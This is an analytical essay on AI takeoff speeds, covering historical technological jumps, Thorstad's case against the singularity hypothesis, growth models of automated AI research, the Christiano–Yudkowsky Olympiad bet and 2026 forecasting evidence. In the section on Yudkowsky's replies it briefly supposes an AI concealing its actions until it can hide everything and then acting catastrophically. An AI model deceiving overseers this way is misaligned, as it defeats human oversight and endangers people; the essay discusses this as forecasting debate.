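Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in explosive power per kilogram. According to Grace, explosives went from about half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful over roughly a thousand years, or one doubling every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. That is another 11 doublings, or about 5,600 years of progress at that rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more detailed data and gets about 7,000 years.

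Early nuclear bombs may not have improved on conventional explosives in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920. The same explosive power from an early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800, or $111,000 including the bomb's share of the Manhattan Project's cost. AI Impacts calls this evidence weak, partly because the price of TNT excludes the other parts of a conventional bomb.

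AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that the difference arises because people search hardest for improvements in the things they care about most, and usually find many small ones. The wider results fit this idea. The 16 trends that concerned a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the doubtful ones, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends.

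The assumed shape of the trend can matter just as much. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But the warships that AI Impacts used for comparison had been growing faster than exponentially, and the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years ahead of a curve that fits them better.

People disagreed in the same way about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Sempere thought it might have been a jump, since it had 175 billion parameters and the largest earlier model, only a few months old, had 17 billion. Commenters replied that its accuracy at predicting text had followed the existing trend, and that any jump was in OpenAI's spending. Sempere agreed that charts of its prediction error showed no jump.

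One critic objected to the whole exercise in Sempere's post, arguing that with enough digging somebody can always find a metric that rose smoothly, though perhaps only a few specialists were watching it. The critic asked whether progress in large ships was continuous from the perspective of Tokugawa Japan or the Aztecs. Sempere replied that he had not explained jumps away in this way. He had counted radar as a big jump even though it went through several versions, and he noted that it had greatly reduced the effectiveness of German submarines. This is a good defense of his survey, but the critic was right that a smooth trend does not help people who were unaware of it.

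How surprising a jump is depends on which technologies the observer follows. The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, cut the time for delivering a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace notes that a ballistic missile can cross the Atlantic only if it travels at thousands of knots, so someone who followed the progress of rockets could have predicted the jump. Someone who followed only bombers would have had no reason to expect it.

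### What prior follows for AI

Before AI Impacts had finished counting jumps, its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considered whether AI was a special case. It called the overall base rate of jumps "extremely low" and found no convincing reason to expect more from AI than from other technologies, but left the question open. AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps by then, so "extremely low" now looks too strong.

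Sempere adjusted in the other direction. He gave AI a 30% chance of ever having a large robust jump and, if it does have one, a 2% chance of it happening in any given year. He admitted that he had no principled way of arriving at these numbers. The table converts these estimates into chances per decade.

| Estimate | Share that ever jump | Chance per year | Chance per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sempere, big jump in any technology | 24% | 1% if it ever jumps | 2.3% |
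| Sempere, large robust jump in any technology | 8% | 1% if it ever jumps | 0.8% |
| Grace, large robust jump in a selected trend | 32% found so far | 0.1% | 1% |
| Sempere, large robust jump in AI | 30% | 2% if it ever jumps | 5.5% |

A forecaster could reasonably start with a 1% to 5% chance per decade that AI will make a jump of this kind. But measuring jumps in years of progress works badly for a technology that improves as fast as AI. If an ability doubles every year, getting ten years ahead takes a sudden improvement of about a thousandfold, and getting a hundred years ahead takes one of about 10^30. An AI system could therefore surprise everyone without counting as even a moderate jump. The count also leaves out measures that start at zero, so it provides no base rate for outcomes that have never happened.

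Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Grace's work in arguing that large jumps are rare, and adds a causal reason. When many people work on a problem, progress becomes the sum of many contributions. With a hundred equal contributions, a tenfold improvement in one raises the total by only 9%. The argument depends on the contributions being able to substitute for one another. The transatlantic record jumped because a plane's speed and range could not substitute for each other.

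Lasting changes in the rate of progress seem to be more common than large jumps. In a quick look at 38 trends, Grace saw a fairly sharp change in 15, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. Something similar may be happening in AI. *TasteVal* (2026) tested the research taste of AI models, roughly their sense of which experiments are worth running, and found that a single exponential trend fitted the results poorly. Progress was slow at first and then sped up, with a clear break between the two periods.

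The counts are rough, but they refute two common generalizations. The first is that technology never jumps. Nuclear weapons are a clear counterexample, and one is enough, however AI Impacts came to study them. The second is that transformative technology always jumps. Penicillin did not cause a jump of even ten years in American syphilis deaths, partly because an older drug, though much more unpleasant to take, already worked about as well. Some jumps also transform very little. The steamship Great Eastern never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years before its owners sold it to a company that used it to lay telegraph cables.

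## Thorstad's argument that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim

An intelligence explosion would be a lasting acceleration, with AI improving AI faster and faster, so a count of single jumps cannot show how likely one is. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) calls the hypothesis that one will happen an extraordinary claim and gives five reasons for doubt. He says that these reasons place a burden on its advocates to produce strong arguments, and that the advocates have not yet done so. He does not say that the reasons make an explosion impossible.

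### What the hypothesis claims

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in the 1960s that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine better than any human at all intellectual work could design an even better machine. Thorstad breaks the modern version, which he calls the singularity hypothesis, into three parts: a quantity (the general intelligence of AI systems), a sustained period in which it grows at an accelerating rate, and a resulting discontinuity in human history, after which people's fate depends on machines far more intelligent than they are. The philosopher David Chalmers, for instance, considers a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

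Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines can have general intelligence and may come close to the human level, though many critics deny both claims. His doubts are about how machine intelligence would grow, so the impressive AI systems built since he wrote do not refute him.

In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. Something that grows by 2% a year needs almost 350 years to become a thousand times larger, while something that doubles every two years needs 20. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Most advocates of the intelligence explosion hypothesis have had hyperbolic growth in mind.

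The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a hyperbolic model in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It starts from a simple equation:

rate of change of intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one unit of intelligence. Suppose that people contribute a constant effort c, that the AI contributes an effort equal to its own intelligence I, and that recalcitrance is 1/I, so that a more intelligent system is easier to improve. Then:

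dI/dt = (c + I) × I

If human effort alone would double the AI's intelligence every 18 months, and the AI starts out contributing as much as the humans, its intelligence after t months is this multiple of the starting level:

2^(t/18) / (2 − 2^(t/18))

The AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and has grown a thousandfold just before 18 months. At 18 months the denominator is zero, so the intelligence is infinite.

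Thorstad emphasizes the word "sustained" because fast growth often slows down. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and under a famous model from 1960, it would have become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion.

### The five reasons for doubt

Thorstad begins with the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, where an extraordinary claim is again one with a low prior probability. He considers it extraordinary to claim that AI will grow more intelligent fast enough, and for long enough, to leave humans as far behind it as mice are behind humans, and he thinks a few suggestive considerations cannot make that claim credible.

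He then argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Transistor counts on chips kept doubling about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but research productivity fell eighteen-fold, so chipmakers had to put in far more money and labor to keep pace. Thorstad doesn't think that AI systems doing research would escape this, because the difficulty comes from the problem, not from whoever works on it.

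Thorstad's third reason is bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole can never become more than ten times faster. Speeding up that nine-tenths by a factor of nine makes the whole only five times faster. Better hardware also requires mines, factories and power stations, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

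His fourth reason is that growth eventually runs into physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more densely makes them overheat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoirs, in which exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance.

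These reasons overlap, and Moore's law is evidence for three of them. If chip research becomes harder because transistors are approaching the size of atoms, then falling productivity and physical limits are the same obstacle, and it would be a mistake to lower the probability of an explosion once for each.

The argument from performance also depends on the choice of scale. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), points out that Elo ratings, which Thorstad uses for chess and Go, are logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Thorstad invites his opponents to supply a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and the odds of winning are such a measure. Linear growth in Elo is therefore weaker evidence against an intelligence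 explosion than it seems, though a program's ability to do AI research may not grow like its odds at chess.

### Chalmers, Bostrom and the burden

Thorstad next asks whether the best philosophical defenses of the hypothesis meet the burden. Chalmers relies on a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he says that the gap in intelligence between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

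Thorstad replies with two convincing criticisms. The first is that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available, so it cannot show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. The second is that intelligence is not the same as skill at design. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer.

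Bostrom suggests that the first computer emulation of a human brain would be easy to improve, that an AI could learn from much more text, such as the Library of Congress, and that it could run on more hardware. Thorstad finds all this plausible but sees no reason to think that the gains would be large and lasting enough for an explosion. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever insight might produce superintelligence, or that AI might become good enough at general reasoning to take over its own improvement. Thorstad replies that these suggestions only restate the hope behind the hypothesis. His complaint about the second suggestion was fair when he wrote, but researchers can now measure how much of the work of improving AI is done by AI.

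Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. He supports this by supposing that AI systems have doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law and improvements in software. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, because doubling transistor counts took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

He is right, but correcting the mistake makes less difference than he implies. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times over that period, while the research needed for each doubling itself doubled only about four times. Recalcitrance in Bostrom's sense is the effort needed for one more unit, not for one more doubling. If transistors are the units, it still fell steeply, roughly as 1/I^0.8. Once the AI does most of the work, and its effort grows in proportion to I, the result is:

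dI/dt ∝ I^1.8

Bostrom's assumption implies that intelligence, I, grows at a rate proportional to I^2. Any power above 1 makes the growth hyperbolic, so an eighteen-fold fall in productivity would not prevent an explosion in this model. Thorstad's case against Bostrom therefore has to rest on his other objection, that intelligence doesn't grow in proportion to transistor counts.

### How growth can speed up while research gets harder

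Economists have a standard way to represent ideas becoming harder to find. In the version that Ord describes, A is the efficiency of AI software and L is the amount of research labor:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher. The number λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If the number of researchers stays the same, progress slows in percentage terms. But if AI does the research, the amount of labor is the available computing power C multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Substituting C × A for L gives:

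dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Growth is now hyperbolic whenever λ is greater than β, even with fixed computing power. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency takes 19% less time than the last. If β is instead 0.9, each doubling takes 15% longer. Ideas become harder to find in both cases, so Thorstad's fishing pond analogy does not show which case applies to AI.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add a second loop, in which higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not change this if automation spreads fast enough, but Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is that some tasks may remain hard to automate for a long time.

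These models also treat copies of an AI as extra researchers. Tom Davidson and a co-author defended the hypothesis against critics such as Thorstad in *rebooting the singularity*. A commenter objected that identical copies would share blind spots. The co-author asked readers to imagine duplicating Ava, a talented researcher at a top laboratory, and argued that her copies could retrain and develop new ideas, while a company that kept hiring humans would have to settle for weaker researchers. The commenter accepted that a few Avas would help in proportion to their number but expected a company made up entirely of Avas to fall into groupthink, so the two disagreed about λ in the equation.

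Ord raises a problem for hyperbolic growth that Thorstad does not. Each round of improvement takes time, because it involves designing, training and testing a new system. If every round takes at least a week, for example, only finitely many fit into a year, and intelligence cannot become infinite however much each round adds. Growth can still be faster than exponential for a while. Ord thinks it plausible that progress would speed up as AI replaced human labor, settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off.

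### Whether accelerating growth is unprecedented

An unusual growth rate does not by itself give a claim a low prior probability. Ord gives the example of the average time between a system's mistakes, which grows hyperbolically if the error rate falls steadily to zero. This time becomes infinite when the mistakes stop, although nothing impossible has happened.

Thorstad is more convincing when he stresses how long the growth would have to last. Growth through many orders of magnitude has to get past every obstacle along the way, and fast growth has often leveled off. But he gives examples of this without counting cases, and he puts no number on the prior, so his opponents can't tell how much evidence would meet their burden of proof.

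Proponents of an intelligence explosion can also claim precedent. A commenter on *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, cited work by the researcher David Roodman and called accelerating growth one of the more robust patterns in world history. Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fits a single accelerating curve to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE, whereas Hanson saw separate modes of steady growth. On Roodman's median path, output becomes infinite in 2047. This can happen if, for example, the growth rate doubles every time the economy does. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250, so an endless series of doublings fits within 2,000 years. Someone who takes this history as the baseline will regard continued acceleration as normal and ask why it should stop.

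But growth did stop accelerating, at least for a time. Trammell and Korinek refer to the Kaldor facts, regularities, including steady growth, that have long held in the most advanced economies. These economies are a more recent and better measured reference class than ancient ones. The change also has a good explanation. For most of history, more people had more ideas, better ideas raised output, and higher output fed more people. Then richer families began to have fewer children, which ended this feedback loop and made the 1960 population model fail.

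AI might restore the loop, because extra output could pay for extra AI workers. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu considered this in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), which reviewed whether AI could speed up economic growth about tenfold. They thought most objections, such as regulation and production bottlenecks, were unlikely to be decisive, and found explosive growth plausible if AI could broadly replace human labor. But they did not think anyone could yet be highly confident of it. Trammell and Korinek likewise concluded that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not.

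Steady growth therefore seems the right default only as long as people, rather than machines, do the work. Much of the presumption against accelerating growth goes away, but only once someone shows that AI can replace people broadly enough. Even then, an economic boom would not prove Thorstad wrong, since he distinguishes claims about economic growth from the much stronger claim that there will be an intelligence explosion.

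### A smaller explosion

Some of Thorstad's critics give up the strongest version of the hypothesis. Davidson and his co-author argue in *rebooting the singularity* that a weaker version is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's abilities in ways that matter for safety.

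Ord shows that this requires little acceleration. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, each year would bring as much progress as a decade does now, leaving much less time for safety research and for governments to respond. Thorstad's own example of a bottleneck, in which a tenth of the work cannot go any faster, would still allow a tenfold speed-up.

In a 2025 interview with Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad called the weak version "an entirely different claim" and accused its supporters of backpedaling. He can fairly hold people to what they said, and his paper weakens any argument that depends on the strong version. But anyone deciding how to prepare for AI also has to consider the weak version, and his five reasons are much weaker objections to it.

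Thorstad does say what supporters of the weaker version would still have to show. If AI improves more slowly, rivals have time to catch up and a single system is less likely to dominate. If AI is less powerful, it may be unable to cause a catastrophe. And if the danger is far off, later generations may be better placed to deal with it. The last point has lost force since he wrote. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company is making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

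### What AI contributed to AI research in 2026

By mid-August, according to the same report, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI labor for every workday of human labor. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. Over the previous six months, they had also had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

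In OpenAI's follow-up in November, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, emphasized that the results were uneven. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed at 75% of those that required writing inference code, which runs finished models.

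This unevenness supports Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks. OpenAI itself expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' time. It also says that computing power limits progress, which fits his argument about physical constraints. However, the overall success rate doubled in seven months, so some of the bottlenecks may not last long.

Coming up with new ideas may be a harder bottleneck to remove. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) concluded in May that everything was in place to automate the engineering side of AI development, but that automating creative research would depend on further progress. In OpenAI's data for August, high-level planning was still a minimal share of the agents' output, though planning may take fewer words than code.

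None of these results shows how much more research each further improvement in AI requires, or how quickly the ability to do research grows with computing power. Thorstad's arguments that ideas get harder to find and that gains from hardware are slow therefore remain largely untested on AI research itself.

Thorstad's claim that an intelligence explosion is extraordinary looks weaker than it did in 2024, at least for the milder version, because AI now does a measurable share of the research. But agents that complete nearly half of the tasks that take a person a few hours are still a long way from AI that is as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. His demand for extraordinary evidence is still reasonable for that stronger claim.

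## Christiano, Yudkowsky and the bet on gradual progress

Thorstad placed the burden of proof on people who expect an intelligence explosion. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects AI to transform the world, but he placed a similar burden on people who think it will do so in one sudden jump, the best known of whom was Yudkowsky. After years of disagreement, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a question about the near future on which their predictions differed, and they found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students.

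### A worse version comes first

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In the essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano called it slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which means it grows about 2.8% a year. Doubling in four years would take growth of 19% a year. So even a slow takeoff would be the fastest boom in history, and AI would change the world a great deal before anyone built a superintelligence.

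The speed of takeoff affects how people should prepare. In a slow takeoff, governments would see that something enormous was happening, and researchers could run tests on AI systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones. In a fast takeoff, people would have little warning, and any method of keeping AI under control would have to be ready beforehand.

Christiano's main argument is that a worse version of a machine is easier to build, so somebody will probably build it earlier, and that a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would have almost as large an effect on the world. He thought history strongly supported this reasoning, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

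Christiano then went through the usual reasons for expecting a jump and asked what would cause one. Some people expected a jump once AI could improve itself, but he argued that a worse AI would already be improving itself more slowly. Others thought that general intelligence depends on one missing ingredient, and he asked why it should. With nuclear weapons the cause of the jump is clear, because a chain reaction either sustains itself or dies out. He wrote that equally strong arguments about AI would largely persuade him, but that he had not found any.

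This was a mild demand for proof. Asking for a cause was reasonable, since large jumps are rare in AI Impacts' count. Christiano also suspected that he had not understood the best arguments for a jump, and according to Astral Codex Ten he still gave a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three. Someone who starts at those odds needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 2 to reach even odds.

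### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky answered the essay almost line by line in a published chat log (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He accepted that worse versions of a technology come first but denied that they have nearly as large an effect. For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor started up in Chicago, the same pile of uranium and graphite was almost critical but produced hardly any power. A year before Bitcoin, nobody had launched a cryptocurrency that used 95% of the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. Similarly, planes broke the transatlantic speed record only once they could fly far enough to cross the ocean.

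Yudkowsky also expected world output to grow at an ordinary rate until AI suddenly killed everyone, so he thought it was the wrong thing to watch. Regulators might keep self-driving cars off the roads for years, and designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would barely speed up its approval. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would have reason to wait until it could hide everything before acting. AI's abilities could therefore improve smoothly while economic growth barely changed. This is a good objection to relying on economic growth as a warning, though it depends on AI being dangerous and deceptive before it is widely useful.

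Christiano and Yudkowsky spent the most effort on the comparison with chimpanzees. Human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains, but only humans have built reactors and spacecraft. Christiano himself considered this the best argument for a fast takeoff. Astral Codex Ten points out that humans evolved from something like a chimpanzee in about 7 million years, out of roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. The same fraction of AI's history since 1955 is about one year. The blogger admits that the comparison is forced.

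Christiano replied that natural selection had never been trying to produce good engineers. Chimpanzees did not benefit much from being slightly better at science, so evolution left easy improvements unmade. AI companies want useful machines and would make those improvements as soon as they found them. He added a point about probability that limits how much the chimpanzees can prove. Suppose there is a 50% chance that his explanation is right, and that the explanation makes the human leap unsurprising. Then the leap had at least a 50% chance of happening even if intelligence usually improves smoothly. Its likelihood ratio in favor of jumps can be at most:

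1 / 0.5 = 2

Yudkowsky called this an "argument from ignorance". He objected that Christiano had shown that AI development differs from evolution, which does not imply that AI will improve smoothly. He thought Christiano was predicting one particular relationship between ability and impact and presenting it as the default. Yudkowsky drew a firmer conclusion from evolution, that a fairly small change to a brain can make it useful for an enormous range of new tasks.

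Christiano and Yudkowsky each needed to defend a prediction. Yudkowsky's example from evolution shows that a discontinuous change is possible. But companies sell intermediate systems and test them constantly, so they are more likely than evolution was to find useful versions along the way.

### Garfinkel's two hypotheses

Part of the disagreement came from treating two events as one. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, distinguishes the sudden emergence of general AI from an "explosive aftermath", in which its abilities grow very quickly once it exists. Either could happen without the other. In an interview from the same year, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he discusses the "brain in a box", a human-like system that appears before AI has changed much else.

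In the slow takeoff Christiano expects, powerful AI emerges gradually, but growth eventually becomes so fast that world output doubles within a year. So an argument that AI will improve itself very quickly does little to refute him. Advocates of sudden emergence need a separate argument that the systems just before powerful AI will be nearly useless.

Garfinkel thought sudden emergence was less likely than gradual emergence, and that a gradual process might leave ample time to deal with the risks. But there might not be enough time, because progress can be continuous and still very fast. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* also makes this distinction. One reader of Christiano's essay observed that laboratories do not release a new system every day. If ability were increasing fast enough, a company two months ahead of its rivals could have an overwhelming advantage even if progress were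 continuous.

### The Olympiad bet

By late 2021 neither man had persuaded the other, so they looked for events to which they would give different probabilities. This was hard because Yudkowsky's theory allowed for many kinds of future, and they found nothing he considered very unlikely that would be settled before a takeoff. They did disagree about the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which school students try to solve six difficult problems. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal, under the contest's time limits, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

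Christiano and Yudkowsky staked their credibility on the result. Christiano proposed that if an AI succeeded, someone who had trusted them equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If none did, that person should trust Christiano only 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky, because both had expected failure. The bet let them avoid arguing about who had the burden of proof, since each had committed in advance to a number that could count against him.

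In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Taking Yudkowsky's forecast as 16%, the likelihood ratio is:

16% / 8% = 2

An observer who started at even odds should move to two to one in Yudkowsky's favor, or from 50% to 67%. An observer who started out thinking there was only a 1% chance that Yudkowsky was the better guide would move to about 2%, and would need seven independent results of this strength to pass 50%.

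Even a ratio of 2 may be too high as evidence about how suddenly AI will take off. The forecasts came from two people who had not studied the Olympiad closely, and a gradualist could easily have expected fast progress in mathematics. One reader guessed in 2022 that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%. Another thought doubling Yudkowsky's credibility would be far too large a change, and Christiano largely agreed. Christiano had also said he would change his mind less if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problem, which is what happened.

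The research group Epoch AI, in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), went further and argued that the medals revealed little about progress. On a difficulty scale devised by a coach of the American team, the five solved problems ranged from 5 to 25. The sixth scored 50, a level that only two other Olympiad problems had reached since 2000. Because no problem was rated between 25 and 50, the new models had almost no chance to show an ability in that range. Google's systems had already solved harder problems than the five, with AlphaProof solving one rated 40 in 2024 and Deep Think solving one rated 30, from an American contest, by May 2025. Epoch AI was more impressed by the new models' reliability, because they had one attempt at each problem and made no logical errors in the five they solved.

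That argument is right about the months before the contest, but the bet covered a much longer period. Given Christiano's forecast, it was already surprising that systems could solve such problems in May 2025. An unusually easy set of problems did help Yudkowsky win, but Christiano had partly allowed for this by raising his estimate considerably because one of the four contests might happen to suit machines.

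### Forecasts that were too slow

The Olympiad was one of many questions on which forecasters underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against about 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, made the largest errors. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, though only slightly.

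| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
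| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

These five misses overlap as evidence, since a model that is better at mathematics is usually better at programming too, and customers will pay more for it. Most forecasters did correctly expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

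Almost everyone underestimated the pace of AI progress, but the people who expected the most dramatic takeoff overestimated it. *AI 2027*, a scenario that several forecasters published in 2025, depicts AI taking over its own development and becoming superintelligent by the end of 2027. Two of them, Lifland and Kokotajlo, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

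### Faster than forecast

A forecast can be far too low even if the growth rate stays constant. Suppose an ability doubles every year, but a forecaster expects it to double every two years. After three years it has grown eightfold, when the forecaster expected less than threefold. The forecaster is surprised only because they chose the wrong rate.

Todd made a mistake of this kind. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Many of the forecasts therefore fell between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued.

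In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a similar error. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The best model at the time managed about five hours. By early March a newer one had reached roughly 12, though the plausible range was 5 to 66 hours because the test had too few long tasks.

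Results that beat the forecasts are evidence against anyone who used history to argue that AI would disappoint. They do little to settle the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky, because both expected AI to become extremely powerful. The Olympiad result slightly favors Yudkowsky as a forecaster, while the rise in revenue slightly favors Christiano, who expected AI to be valuable well before it was superhuman at everything.

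### A change in the rate

There is good evidence that the rate of progress has also changed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index combining many tests began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies started training models to reason at length. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks they can complete, and that length began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reached the same broad conclusions after preparing the data in four ways, one of which corrects for the appearance of acceleration that frequent releases can create.

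A much larger change appeared in November 2026, when Pachocki published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. The loss measures how poorly it predicts text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After the first three words, the model assigns some probability to "chocolate". The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so 50% gives 0.69 and 60% gives 0.51. The loss for the text is the average over all its words.

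In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model assigned to the correct next piece of code therefore grew by about 2% a year before February 2026 and has grown by about 17% a year since.

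This does not mean that AI overall is improving seven times faster. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) emphasizes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). The Swedish article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that two capability indexes show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. To explain this mismatch, METR offered the hypothesis that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

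The break may also have a fairly ordinary explanation. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and released two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the old rate was unusually low and the new one may not last. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI used only a small sample of code, and that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this and expects progress to keep accelerating.

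*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, and METR's guess that AI doing AI research accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. But the blogger nostalgebraist later pointed out (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's progress had sped up by a similar amount in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to be the reason. Anthropic may have adopted the same training methods later.

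If this is a lasting acceleration, it fits Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's. Christiano predicted that AI would be mediocre at improving AI before it was great at it, and a twofold speed-up is roughly what we would expect from mediocre help. The support is modest, because Yudkowsky also allowed for weaker precursors, and it doesn't show that an explosion will follow. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the results as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, since a shortage of computing power could still slow it down.

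### No large jump so far

None of this is large enough to count as a jump by AI Impacts' standard, which required ten years of progress in one step for even a moderate jump. Nine months at OpenAI's new rate would put its models' loss about four and a half years ahead of the old trend, and the company spread that gain over several models.

Smaller jumps are hard to tell from changes in rate when there are few data points. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's models and found that a jump at Claude Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, fitted the data quite well. METR had argued only against a jump with no change in rate.

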